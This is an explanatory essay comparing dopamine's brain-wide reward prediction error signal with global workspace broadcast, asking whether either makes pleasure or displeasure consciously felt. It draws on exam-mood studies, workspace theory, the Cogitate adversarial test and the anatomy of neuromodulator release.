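# Do Brain-Wide Chemical Error Signals Make Pleasure and Displeasure Felt? Neuromodulatory and Global-Workspace Broadcast Compared

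## What are the two kinds of broadcast, and why might either make an error signal felt?

A small population of cells in the midbrain releases the chemical dopamine over large parts of the brain. Much of that release follows the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal receives, or newly expects, and the reward it had expected. In separate work on consciousness, global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain distributes it to many specialised systems at once. Both ideas involve wide broadcast, which suggests that people might feel the chemical error signal itself, as pleasure when things go better than expected and as displeasure when they go worse.

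The question here concerns felt valence, meaning the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience for the one who has it. Researchers also use "valence" and "reward" for any quantity that counts in favour of something. In the mathematics of reward learning, for example, "reward" is a number that the calculation is designed to maximise, and a program can maximise it without enjoying anything. Kishida and Sands want to explain feelings with this mathematics in their 2021 preprint, *A Dynamic Affective Core to bind the Contents, Context, and Value*, but even they warn that "reward" in it does not mean the experience of reward.

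Experience may also lack valence. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a survey of theories of consciousness, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) allow for a conscious being whose experiences are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They also report that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger lists consciousness and negative valence as separate requirements for suffering. So someone who argues that a signal is conscious must still argue separately that it feels good or bad.

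### A better grade than expected

In *Depression is associated with blunted affective responses to naturalistic reward prediction errors*, Villano and Heller (2024) studied how hundreds of University of Miami students felt when their exam grades differed from their predictions. The students predicted their grades soon after each exam, then rated their feelings every 45 minutes for about eight hours after seeing the real grade. According to the fitted model, a grade 15 points above the prediction raised positive feeling by 0.71 standard deviations, measured against the student's own ordinary days. After seven and a half hours, it was still raised by about 0.14 standard deviations. A grade 15 points below the prediction lowered positive feeling by 1.94 standard deviations, and it was still 0.65 standard deviations lower at the end.

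*Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence*, a preprint, goes further than these results, reporting that in its task the errors drove reported feeling, and the expectations and outcomes themselves added a negligible amount. In the exam study, the researchers calculated the error by subtracting one grade from another. They also found that students with more symptoms of depression got less of a lift from a good surprise, so the same gap between grades went with different amounts of feeling. They did not record dopamine, so we can't tell from the study whether the students' dopamine signals differed too.

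### The chemical broadcast

A neuromodulator is a chemical, such as dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin or acetylcholine, that changes how neurons respond and learn. It can make a neuron more or less sensitive to other incoming signals without carrying a detailed message itself. A neuromodulatory broadcast occurs when a small group of neurons with branching axons releases such a chemical over a wide area of the brain.

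The standard formula for the error, as Kishida and Sands set it out, is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received now, and V(now) is the value the learner had assigned to its present situation. V(next) is the estimated value of the situation that follows, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the student expected a value of 4 on an arbitrary scale, receives a reward of 10, and nothing relevant follows, then δ = 10 + 0 − 4 = +6.

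The learner then adds a fraction of the error to its estimate. This fraction is called the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, the estimate rises from 4 to 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.6. If another reward of 10 arrives in the same situation, the error is 5.4 and the estimate rises to 5.14. The error shrinks as the prediction improves. A reward of only 1 at the start would have given a negative error, δ = −3.

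Because of the middle term, γV(next), news that something good is coming can produce a positive error. The good thing itself then produces no error if it is fully expected. Suppose the professor sends a cheerful email, and from past experience the student's brain values the situation after such an email at 10. The email itself brings no reward, so with γ at 0.9 the error on reading it is 0 + 9 − 4 = +5. When the grade then appears, worth exactly the 10 she now expects, the error is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0.

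Dopamine neurons behave in much this way. Schultz (2016), in *Dopamine reward prediction error coding*, reports that most dopamine neurons in the midbrains of humans, monkeys and rodents signal the error. In the recordings that Kishida and Sands describe, the neurons at first fire in response to an unexpected squirt of juice. After training, they fire in response to a light that predicts the juice instead of to the juice itself, and they fall silent if the juice doesn't come. The response depends on how the reward compares with the prediction, not on its size alone. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, the same reward excites the neurons when the prediction is low and inhibits them when it is high.

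*Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that 75 to 80 per cent of midbrain dopamine neurons respond to an unpredicted food or liquid reward with a burst that begins in under 100 milliseconds and lasts under 200 milliseconds. The student's good mood outlasts the burst by several hours, so the mood can't simply be the burst. The burst might still be the first jolt of pleasure, or it might start some slower process that sustains the mood.

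Dopamine also has difficulty signalling bad outcomes, because dopamine neurons normally fire only about 3 to 5 times a second. They can triple their rate for a good surprise but can do little for a bad one except stop. Kishida and Sands conclude that a missed reward and a loss of any size would produce the same pause, so dopamine could not signal how bad an outcome is. *Updating dopamine reward signals* argues that a pause in nearly all the neurons at once is a powerful signal, much as switching off the lights in a dim hall is more noticeable than tripling them. These points can both be right, since the receiving cells may reliably detect a pause but get little information from it about the size of a loss. If so, an account of felt displeasure probably needs more than dopamine, and Kishida and Sands propose a second system for negative outcomes, with serotonin as a candidate.

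Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, writes that dopamine neurons send a "global reward signal" to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain involved in learning and action, and to the frontal cortex. These regions make up a large part of the brain, but not all of it.

### The workspace broadcast

The student also *sees* that she got 85. Global workspace theory is about this part of the story. Chandaria and colleagues explain it with the metaphor of a theatre, which the psychologist Bernard Baars made popular. Specialised systems for vision, language, memory, movement and so on work in parallel in the dark. Many pieces of information compete for a small lit stage, and the winner becomes available to the whole audience. Workspace broadcast is this distribution of one selected content to many systems that can each use it. (Workspace theorists attach further conditions,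 including the sudden spread of activity that they call ignition.)

Once "85 in chemistry" wins the competition, different systems can use the same content in different ways. The student's memory can store it, her speech systems can put it into a text message, and her planning systems can drop the idea of retaking the course. Other systems can compare it with her guess of 70, and "better than I thought" may then win the competition and be broadcast too.

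This availability for report, reasoning and the control of action is called conscious access. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, such as seeing the number on the screen or feeling the warmth of relief. The two usually occur together, but philosophers disagree about whether one can occur without the other. According to Chandaria and colleagues, some researchers think workspace theory explains only access and leaves open why broadcast should come with any experience. Its defenders answer that global availability is central to what people mean by conscious experience in practice. Felt valence is phenomenal, so a reader who thinks the theory explains only access needs another premise to conclude that broadcast makes pleasure felt.

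### Causes of an experience and parts of it

An enabling condition of an experience is something the experience needs in order to occur but that is not part of what the person experiences. Similarly, a film needs electricity to be visible on a screen, but the electric current is not part of the picture.

Consciousness could easily depend on dopamine. Kishida and Sands cite experiments in which dopamine neurons promote wakefulness, and Bao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Levels Fluctuate Across Different States of Consciousness*, describe the dopamine system as pivotal in modulating general anaesthesia. *Dopaminergic brainstem disconnection is common to pharmacological and pathological consciousness perturbation* links both anaesthesia and disorders of consciousness to the disconnection of a dopamine source in the brainstem, though its brain scans were too slow to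 show whether the change starts there or in the cortex. If it does start in the brainstem, that would mean people need working dopamine systems to be conscious, but not that they feel dopamine's error signals.

### The argument

The reasoning that connects the two broadcasts is short:

1. Dopamine carries a signed reward prediction error across the brain.
2. Whatever the brain broadcasts across itself is conscious.
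3. So people feel the error, as pleasant when it is positive and as unpleasant when it is negative.

The dopamine premise has good support, with some qualifications. For example, *Prediction error in dopamine neurons during associative learning* (2024) describes the broadcasting of reward prediction errors as the long-standing view but notes that more recent work offers alternative models of what dopamine computes. Even if the premise is true, the argument has a worse problem, because "broadcast" may not mean the same thing in both premises. In the dopamine premise, it means that a chemical reaches many places and changes how the cells there respond, whereas in the workspace premise, it means that many systems receive a selected content and can use it. Heating and a memo to all staff can both reach every office in a building, but only the memo contains information that people can use in a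 meeting. If dopamine is more like the heating, the conclusion does not follow, however widely the chemical spreads.

According to Schultz's 2015 review, certain neurons in the striatum, amygdala and frontal cortex also carry reward prediction errors, but they project to select groups of cells, while dopamine neurons broadcast widely. If wide reach makes an error felt, then people feel an error when dopamine neurons carry it but not when these narrower pathways carry the same error. That would be surprising, and a defender of the argument has to accept it or explain what else makes the difference.

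There are three possible answers. The most ambitious is that the two broadcasts are the same, or nearly so, because dopamine release already does what the workspace requires. The argument then succeeds. This answer predicts that the student feels pleasure when the dopamine burst occurs, even if she has somehow not taken in the grade.

Alternatively, the two broadcasts may differ, and only the workspace broadcast may make an error signal felt. Dopamine may then help to cause a feeling, or keep her awake to have one, but she feels the good surprise only when some system turns the error into a content, such as "this is better than I expected", and that content wins access to the workspace. A dopamine burst that never led to such a content would change what she learns without affecting how she feels.

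The remaining possibility is that the two broadcasts differ and the chemical one has its own effect on experience. Dopamine, or several neuromodulators together, might change what an experience is like without themselves becoming something she can report, so that the same "85" looks brighter to her and she cannot say why. Kishida and Sands lean towards a similar view. They start from an existing theory that consciousness depends on a shifting, integrated network of brain regions. They argue that this network represents the contents and context of experience but leaves out the systems that give those contents value, so they add the dopamine and serotonin systems as necessary members. They acknowledge that the link between split-second dopamine release and experience is still hypothetical, because the experiments that measured such release in people did not ask participants how they felt.

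There is little direct evidence so far that dopamine makes its own contribution to conscious experience. *The Molecular Organization of Self-awareness* calls it "instrumental in conscious experience" because pergolide, a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors, made people more accurate at recognising words and more confident that they had seen them. But dopamine could have this effect even if it were only an enabling condition for conscious experience. In *Conscious perception and the modulatory role of dopamine*, a different dopamine drug, cabergoline, had no detectable effect on conscious perception in 30 volunteers. Both experiments tested visual perception, and a drug's effect on perception could be independent of its effect on pleasure.

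## What must a broadcast do to count as conscious access?

The argument from dopamine to feeling depends on the premise that whatever the brain broadcasts across itself is conscious. But workspace theory originally made broadcast only one of five conditions that an event has to meet to be conscious (Baars, 1988, *A cognitive theory of consciousness*). In the preface to a 2011 edition, Baars complained that many discussions of his theory deal with only a fifth of it.

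### Baars's experts

Baars imagines a group of experts who work separately but share a blackboard, where each can read whatever the others write. He then replaces the blackboard with megaphones, one for each expert, wired together so that switching one on switches off the rest. The two setups are equivalent for his purposes, because in both, a message reaches everyone and only one can go out at a time. He thinks this limit follows from the purpose of the system, since making the same message available to every part of the brain means that other messages have to wait.

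Communicating this way takes a lot of resources, but Baars argues that it is useful because a brain sometimes faces a problem without any sign of which specialist can solve it. He compares this with looking for a child lost in a large city. It makes sense to search around home and school first. If that fails, it may help to broadcast a message to the whole city, even though only the few people who recognise it as relevant to them will respond.

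Baars gives six arguments of varying strength that conscious information travels this widely. One draws on biofeedback. People can learn to control a single motor unit (a nerve cell and the muscle fibres it drives) in about half an hour if a loudspeaker clicks whenever the unit fires, and some learn to play drum rolls on it. Baars infers that the brain makes the conscious click available almost everywhere, and that local systems then respond or not. But a chemical broadcast could explain much of this learning. If each click counts as a small success, dopamine released over a wide area could strengthen whichever connections had just been active, and the right cells would learn without receiving any information about the clicks.

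His argument from error detection is harder to explain away like this. Someone who is conscious of a sentence can notice a mispronounced vowel, a wrong word, bad grammar or an odd tone of voice. Noticing each of these takes different knowledge, so many specialists must have access to the same sentence, and each must use it differently. A signal that carried only "better" or "worse" would not contain enough information for them to do this.

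Baars sets four other conditions for a message to be conscious. It must be internally consistent, because contradictory messages cancel each other out. It must be informative, meaning that other systems have to adapt to it. It must be accessible to what he calls the self-system. Finally, he suggests more tentatively that it must take a form like perception, imagery, bodily feeling or inner speech, and last for a minimum time, which he puts at 50 to 250 milliseconds.

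An event that fails any of these conditions is unconscious, however widely it is broadcast. Baars suggests that the brain might broadcast background information everywhere without anyone being conscious of it, because the rest of the system has already adapted to it. So the premise is false as it stands, even on the original version of the theory. Reward prediction errors fit the informativeness condition fairly well, since they disappear once a reward is fully predicted, much as conscious events fade when they become routine. But they would still have to meet the other conditions.

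### The neuronal version

Starting in 1998, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues turned this psychological theory into a claim about neurons. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020) give the standard statement in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*. They distinguish the level of consciousness, such as being awake or comatose, from its content, such as a red rose. They object that Baars conflated the two when he proposed a diffuse activating system in the brainstem and thalamus as the workspace.

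Their own workspace consists of neurons with long axons that connect distant regions of the cortex in both directions. These neurons are densest in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, but also occur in parietal, temporal and cingulate areas. They link the systems specialised for perception, movement, memory, attention and evaluation.

Suppose the student from the exam study glances at the "85" on her screen. In the simulations that Mashour and colleagues describe, a fast wave of activity first runs from lower sensory areas to higher ones. Slower feedback connections then send activity back down, strengthening the input that started the wave. If the input is strong enough and the workspace isn't busy with something else, the loop sustains itself and activity suddenly spreads, which is called ignition. Some workspace neurons then code for "85" while the rest fall quiet, which keeps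 other contents out. If the input is weaker, the wave dies away.

Recordings from people fit this picture fairly well. Brain activity can look the same at first whether people report a stimulus or miss it, then diverges at about 200 to 300 milliseconds. In one set of experiments, researchers could tell from activity in *visual* areas whether someone had detected a sound, which is expected if the brain broadcasts what it detects. Unseen stimuli can leave activity that lasts for more than a second, but it decays gradually and never ignites, so long-lasting activity alone doesn't make something conscious.

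It is less clear which brain wave marks the moment of access. Dehaene and Changeux used to favour a late one called the P3b. But when people see stimuli irrelevant to their task, an earlier wave remains and the P3b disappears. Mashour and colleagues leave open whether the P3b reflects what people do with a stimulus after seeing it, or whether people never fully saw the irrelevant stimuli.

Dehaene has also listed the ways in which information in the brain can stay unconscious, most recently in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), a set of position statements from a 2022 debate. Information is unconscious when it exists only in the strengths of synapses, the connections between neurons. If dopamine errors teach the brain by changing those strengths, what it learns is unconscious until the brain uses it. Information also stays unconscious in neurons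 with no working connection to the workspace, and Dehaene's example is neurons in the brainstem. Dopamine neurons sit at the top of the brainstem, but they send axons to the frontal cortex, so their location doesn't settle whether they count as disconnected.

He applies the same requirement to feelings. He writes that if someone is conscious of being sad, the information that she is sad must be in the workspace, just as information about a face must be there if she is conscious of the face.

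Reaching the workspace neurons may not be enough for conscious access. In his 2025–2026 lecture course at the Collège de France, *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, Dehaene describes "failed ignition", in which workspace neurons are briefly active but the person remains unconscious of the stimulus.

### Six requirements

Taken together, these texts require the following of a broadcast that amounts to conscious access:

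1. It has a specific content. In the account that Mashour and colleagues give, ignition activates the particular neurons that code for what the person is conscious of, so "85" and "58" need different patterns.
2. The content has won a competition for limited space. Baars derives this from the need to send one message to the whole system, and in the neuronal version the winning neurons are active while the others are inhibited.
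3. Many consumer systems receive it. A consumer system is a brain system, such as memory, planning or speech, that takes up a broadcast content and uses it. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001), mention perceptual categorisation, long-term memory, evaluation and intentional action.
4. Those systems can use it flexibly. In his statement for Mudrik and colleagues, Dehaene describes the brain combining the information in new ways and routing it wherever a task needs it, including to the circuits for speech. As with the lost child, most systems may ignore any given message.
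5. It lasts long enough to use. Dehaene and Naccache ask for a minimal duration, which Dehaene now puts at about 100 to 200 milliseconds.
6. Signals travel both ways. The workspace neurons take information from the specialised systems and send signals back that amplify or suppress them. Baars, too, describes feedback from the receivers to the source of the message.

Every version of the theory requires a specific content, competition, many consumers and flexible use. The versions differ more on how much is broadcast at once and how suddenly the broadcast begins. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, think a conscious moment holds between one and four unrelated items. Dehaene allows only one, though it can be as complex as a speaking person's face, voice and words combined. He also requires a sudden onset, whereas in 1988 Baars thought access might build up like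 a snowball as more systems supported it.

All these accounts include two-way signalling, but they give it different roles. In the neuronal version it produces ignition. Baars and colleagues compare it to a fire department that hears a general alarm, locates the source, and then starts talking to the people there. They also think that a broadcast can start almost anywhere in the cortex and thalamus, including the sensory areas at the back, while Dehaene expects the prefrontal cortex to carry a code for every conscious content. Nobody has specified how many consumers count as "many", which *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness* treats as a major weakness of the theory.

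Victor Lamme, who defends a rival theory, would accept much of this as an account of access but deny that it explains experience. He argues that feedback loops within the visual cortex may be enough for a person to see something, and that the person needs wider loops only to report it. Dehaene would call the state with only local loops preconscious, meaning that the information is strong enough to enter the workspace but attention is elsewhere. He acknowledges in his lectures that this category is still controversial. If Lamme is right and the same is true of pleasure, a person could feel pleasure without a broadcast that meets all six requirements.

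### The adversarial test

The Cogitate Consortium published a large test of the neuronal theory in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). The test compared it with integrated information theory, a rival that places consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed beforehand on what each predicted and what would count as failure. Researchers who belonged to neither side then collected and analysed the data.

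The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, all easy to see, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for a couple of targets, so most pictures needed no response. The researchers scanned 120 people with fMRI, measured magnetic fields from the brains of another 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 34 patients.

Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about the pictures whether or not they mattered to the task. It also predicted that this region would ignite briefly when a picture appeared and again when it vanished, with the brain storing the content silently in between. The theory therefore requires each ignition to last only a short time, perhaps 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, even when a person looks at a face for a second and a half.

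The results were mixed. Using the implanted electrodes, the researchers could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy from activity at the back of the brain, for about as long as the picture was on the screen. From prefrontal activity, they could do so with about 70 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50, and only for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. This still supports global workspace theory, as does some content-specific synchronisation between frontal and early visual areas. But the prefrontal recordings mostly lacked information about which way a face was turned, even though the participants could plainly see it, and the ignition predicted at the end of the picture was generally missing. Integrated information theory also predicted sustained synchronisation within the back of the cortex, which did not appear.

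*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the missing ignition can't be just a measurement problem, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the pictures appeared, and other areas responded when they vanished. It is less certain that the orientation information is really missing. Dehaene points to recordings from monkeys' prefrontal neurons in which his colleagues could read off quite detailed visual information, so human electrodes may be too coarse to pick up a code that exists. In his recent lectures, one of the theory's main predictions is still that the workspace, including its prefrontal neurons, contains a complete code for conscious contents. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan the next test of the two theories against each other, in monkeys and mice.

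Supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data, and the consortium declined to give a verdict. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could revise the theory's anatomical claims and keep its computational core. The result therefore counts more against Dehaene's claims about the prefrontal cortex and the timing of ignition than against the idea that conscious contents are available for many uses. It does not support the looser idea that any signal that reaches widely enough is conscious.

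### Receiving a message and using it

The Cogitate experiment measured where and when information was present, but it could not show whether other systems *used* it. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) devised a test for this in small artificial networks, where they could intervene on every message.

In He and Wu's main network, one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. The modules can communicate only through a shared workspace, so the network needs the workspace to answer "Where is the football?" In one example, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. He and Wu replace the first module's message with one it sent in a different scenario, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the receiving module doesn't use the message, the network should answer "room". If the message already contains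 a finished answer and the module passes it on, the network should answer "kitchen". But if the module takes "Bill" from the message and looks up his location in its own memory, the network should answer "hospital".

The networks gave the "hospital" kind of answer in 97.2 per cent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 per cent when He and Wu left the message alone. In another version, a single message went to three modules that held information on people's locations, colours and access rights. After the message was swapped, all three correctly combined the new one with their stored information in 84 per cent of cases. This is a small-scale example of what workspace theorists mean by flexible use.

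Other networks had the same kind of broadcast but used it differently, or hardly at all. In one design, a single module could read all the facts, and the networks' answers barely depended on the broadcast even though it reached every module. These networks answered every question correctly, and they still got 2,017 of 2,048 right when He and Wu erased everything the modules received from the workspace. Swapping in a different broadcast changed none of their answers. In another comparison, two networks with the same design but different training data both failed without the workspace, although one was passing on finished answers and the other was combining information.

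These are tiny systems, and He and Wu did not test ignition, limited capacity, persistence or report. Still, the same problem arises in interpreting experiments on dopamine. If an animal stops learning when a researcher blocks dopamine, she knows that learning depends on the signal, but not whether memory, planning and the control of action each receive "better than expected" and use it in their own way. To find out, she would have to change only the error and check whether each system changed in a way that fit the new content.

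## How widely do neuromodulators spread an error, and what do they tell their targets?

If dopamine carries a "better than expected" signal to memory, planning and the control of action, that signal comes from very few cells. Beeler and Dreyer (2019), in *Synchronicity*, put the number of midbrain dopamine neurons at 20,000 to 40,000 in rodents and 400,000 to 600,000 in humans. The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons in all. Dopamine neurons signal to the rest of the brain along their axons, so the layout of those axons limits what the signal can be.

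### Few cells, long axons

The axons are very long relative to the size of the brain. *Complete morphologies of basal forebrain cholinergic neurons in the mouse* compares measurements from several species, including eight rat neurons traced from the substantia nigra, one of the two main midbrain dopamine regions, into the striatum. These neurons averaged 47 centimetres of axon each, in a brain about two centimetres long. According to *Living on the edge with too many mouths to feed*, one such axon forms about 100,000 to 245,000 contacts in the striatum. Beeler and Dreyer estimate one to two million in humans.

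This branching produces a lot of overlap. *Emerging regenerative medicine and tissue engineering strategies for Parkinson's disease* reports that one of these rodent dopamine neurons reaches about 75,000 of the 2.79 million neurons in the striatum on one side of the brain, or 2.7 per cent. Between 95 and 194 dopamine neurons act on each striatal neuron, so it responds to something like their combined output rather than to any one of them in isolation.

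Dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area make far fewer contacts than those in the neighboring substantia nigra. *Habitual behavior and dopamine cell vulnerability in Parkinson disease* gives a figure of about 12,000 to 30,000 for a ventral tegmental neuron in a rodent. These neurons project mainly to the lower part of the striatum and the frontal cortex, and researchers associate them more closely with reward. The neurons most likely to carry an error about an exam grade therefore make about an eighth as many contacts as the substantia nigra neurons, which have the highest figures for dopamine.

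Dopamine is also much sparser in the cortex than in the striatum. Spühler and Hauri (2013), in *Decoding the Dopamine Signal in Macaque Prefrontal Cortex*, report that in a region at the very front of the monkey brain, each potential release site is on average 9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) from its nearest neighbour. In the striatum, any point is within about 1 micrometre of a dopamine axon's swellings. Dopamine is sparse in the sensory cortex too. Using a computer model of part of the young rat's sensory cortex, Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems*, estimate that about three dopamine fibres contact each neuron, if the fibres act only at direct contacts. That estimate rests on several untested assumptions, but it is far below the hundred or more in the striatum.

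Noradrenaline and serotonin cover more of the brain, but more thinly. They are made mostly by cells in two small brainstem groups, the locus coeruleus and the raphe nuclei. Together these cells' axons run throughout the brain, but an individual cell need not reach all of it. Colangelo and colleagues cite a count of 11,500 serotonin neurons in the rat's dorsal raphe nucleus, of which about 12 per cent project to the main area for touch. *Distribution of VGLUT3 in Highly Collateralized Axons* describes a single serotonin neuron from the same nucleus with 11 centimetres of axon. The axon had 2,131 swellings in the striatum and 311 in a restricted patch of the prefrontal cortex, as well as branches to the olfactory tubercle. That neuron could deliver the same signal to several distant regions, though to only a small part of each.

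Colangelo and colleagues found that acetylcholine fibres were the densest of the three systems they measured in two-week-old rats, with 1.4 times as many swellings per volume of cortex as the fibres that carry dopamine and perhaps some noradrenaline, and 2.3 times as many as the serotonin fibres. If wide reach through the cortex made a signal felt, acetylcholine would be a better candidate than dopamine.

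### Release into the space between cells

At an ordinary synapse, one neuron signals to one other by releasing a chemical across a gap of a few tens of nanometres, and receptors directly opposite respond within about a millisecond. Dopamine mostly works differently. Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser (2024) report in *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* that only about 1 per cent of the swellings on dopamine axons sit against a structure like the receiving side of a synapse. The large counts of "synapses" above are therefore counts of places where an axon might release dopamine.

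Most dopamine instead enters the fluid between cells and drifts until it reaches a receptor, is diluted, or is pumped back into a dopamine axon. This is volume transmission, which Özçete and colleagues define as release from vesicles (tiny packets of the chemical) that acts beyond a single synaptic contact. One packet can affect several cells if their receptors are close enough. Even where a dopamine axon forms a synapse, the simulations in *Dopamine release, diffusion and uptake* show most of the dopamine leaving the gap in under a millisecond.

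Dopamine doesn't get far at a useful strength, though. Özçete and colleagues estimate that a packet holds between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of molecules. As the packet opens, the concentration at its mouth must be hundreds of millimolar. Within a few milliseconds and a few micrometres, it probably falls to the nanomolar range, a drop of a millionfold or more. The receptors are also slow because they work through a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell, so a response begins only after tens of milliseconds.

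How many cells a signal reaches depends heavily on whether it spreads by volume transmission. Colangelo and colleagues modelled acetylcholine with and without such spread, using the same measured density of swellings. A fibre affected about 300 neurons on average when it acted only at direct contacts, and about 7,100 when each release site affected everything within 5 micrometres. The timing of acetylcholine's effects in real cortex fitted direct contacts, or weak volume transmission, better than strong volume transmission.

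### How local is dopamine?

Researchers disagree about whether a typical cell is close enough to a release site to respond. Spühler and Hauri simulated a cube of monkey prefrontal cortex 64 micrometres across, with release sites scattered at the density they had measured. At an ordinary firing rate, the dopamine concentration averaged 26 nanomolar but ranged from 9.5 to 250 across locations. They concluded that every point in the cube had enough dopamine to activate receptors in their most sensitive state, which would make dopamine a broadcast signal that is stronger in some places than others.

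The conclusion depends on how sensitive dopamine receptors are in a living brain. Early measurements suggested that D2 receptors, one of the main classes, respond to dopamine at around 25 nanomolar, while D1 receptors need about 1,000 nanomolar. Özçete and colleagues argue that both classes may need much higher concentrations than the D2 figure suggests. They also think the steady low level of dopamine that instruments detect is probably an artefact of averaging brief, concentrated bursts over a large volume and a long time. If they are right, a receptor 5 micrometres from the nearest release site may not respond to ordinary background release.

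Working release sites are also rarer than the swellings. Özçete and colleagues report that about three quarters of the swellings on dopamine axons in the striatum lack detectable levels of the proteins that organise fast release.

Özçete and colleagues favour a compromise called the domain-overlap model. When dopamine neurons fire at their slow background rate, each release affects only a small domain around its site, and different sites release at different moments. When many neurons fire together, as they do after an unexpected reward, the domains overlap and the dopamine reaches receptors that no single site could have reached. On this model, the burst that carries a positive error is much closer to a broadcast than background activity is. However, the model was built for the striatum, where dopamine axons are dense, and they doubt that it would work for neuromodulators with sparse axons,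 whose domains are less likely to meet.

Yee, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete spatiotemporal encoding of striatal dopamine transmission*, added evidence for the small domains. They imaged striatal neurons with D2 receptors while recording the cells' electrical responses. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Acts Locally, Not Globally*, activating a sparse set of release sites produced localised dopamine signals and separate responses at different places on the receiving cell's branches. The same receptors also set off two chains of reactions inside the cell, which spread over different distances and times. So dopamine can affect one part of a neuron without affecting the rest in the same way.

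CU Anschutz's announcement, *New discovery reveals dopamine operates with surgical precision*, goes further than the experiment when it contrasts this with the old idea of a chemical "broadcast system" and compares dopamine to a postal service. Yee and colleagues got their localised signals by activating only a few sites, while a reward prediction error involves many neurons firing at nearly the same time. Their result fits the domain-overlap model, which predicts local effects when few sites are active and wide effects when many neurons fire together.

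### Same error, different changes

An error that reached many synapses and changed them all equally would be of little use for learning. In theories of learning, a three-factor rule deals with this problem. A synapse changes only when activity before it, activity after it and a third, widely shared signal combine. In a simple form,

Δw = η · δ · e

Here Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, η is the learning rate and δ is the reward prediction error. The eligibility trace, e, is a short-lived mark that recent activity on both sides of the synapse leaves at that synapse.

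Suppose the student opens the grades app on her phone, and a moment later the 85 appears, producing an error of +6. One synapse helped to produce the tap that opened the app, and its trace is still at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, that synapse changes by 0.1 × 6 × 0.5 = +0.3. A neighbouring synapse played no part in the tap, so its trace is 0 and it changes by 0.1 × 6 × 0 = 0. Both synapses receive the same +6, which carries no information about the phone or the tap. They change by different amounts because their local traces differ.

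Timing also matters because the trace fades. *Learning touch preferences with a tactile robot using dopamine modulated STDP* describes several computational models that use slowly decaying traces to link an event with a later reward. If the trace in the example halved every second, a further three-second wait for the page to load would reduce the change from 0.3 to about 0.04. Such a trace could not last from her revision to her result, so to learn from the grade that her flashcards worked, she would presumably have to remember them, making the relevant synapses active again when the error arrived.

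Even with traces, a shared error can strengthen the wrong connections if several possible actions were active at once. *Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning in a computational model* addresses this by dividing the striatum into channels, one for each action. A brief pause in acetylcholine allows learning only in the channel that carried out the action, while the dopamine signal remains global. In an earlier version of the model without this gating, stimuli interfered with each other. Adding the second, more local chemical signal reduced this interference without adding information to the dopamine signal.

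The effect also depends on the receiving cell's receptors. Dopamine tends to make the striatum's main output neurons more excitable if they carry mostly D1 receptors and less excitable if they carry mostly D2 receptors. About half of these neurons fall into each group. Serotonin has 14 receptor subtypes and noradrenaline has nine, so a rise in either chemical can also affect different cells differently.

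### One number or many?

The example assumed that the whole brain receives the same +6. According to Beeler and Dreyer, researchers increasingly dispute the idea of a single shared number, or "scalar".

In the studies that Beeler and Dreyer review, only about a quarter of pairs of dopamine neurons have significantly correlated firing rates. Training can make correlations more common. In one set of recordings, trial-to-trial fluctuations were correlated in 34 per cent of pairs when the animals first met a task, 49 per cent after eight weeks and 66 per cent after sixteen. So dopamine neurons don't seem to be wired to fire in unison, but they can come to do so, particularly around important events.

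This evidence against a scalar is weaker than it looks, because two neurons can respond to a reward in the same way on average and still fluctuate independently from trial to trial. Beeler and Dreyer note that a high proportion of dopamine neurons do respond similarly to the same stimuli. A striatal cell influenced by 100 neurons would average out most of the independent noise, reducing it tenfold in the ideal case.

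Systematic differences between regions are harder to dismiss, because averaging within a region doesn't remove them. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues traced dopamine neurons to their targets and measured their activity with light. Their results suggest that the neurons supplying different parts of the striatum carry distinct signals, which could suit those parts' different functions.

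One such difference is in time scale. Wei, Mohebi and Berke, in *A Spectrum of Time Horizons for Dopamine Signals*, found that dopamine pulses in different parts of the striatum carry reward prediction errors over different time scales. The signals were slowest in the lower striatum, faster in the upper middle part and fastest in the upper outer part. Suppose unexpected news promises a reward of 10 three steps from now. A region with a discount factor of 0.9 per step values the news at 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3. A region with a factor of 0.5 values it at 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25. If neither region expected any reward, the news produces an error of about 7.3 in the first and 1.25 in the second, so the two regions do not share a single error value.

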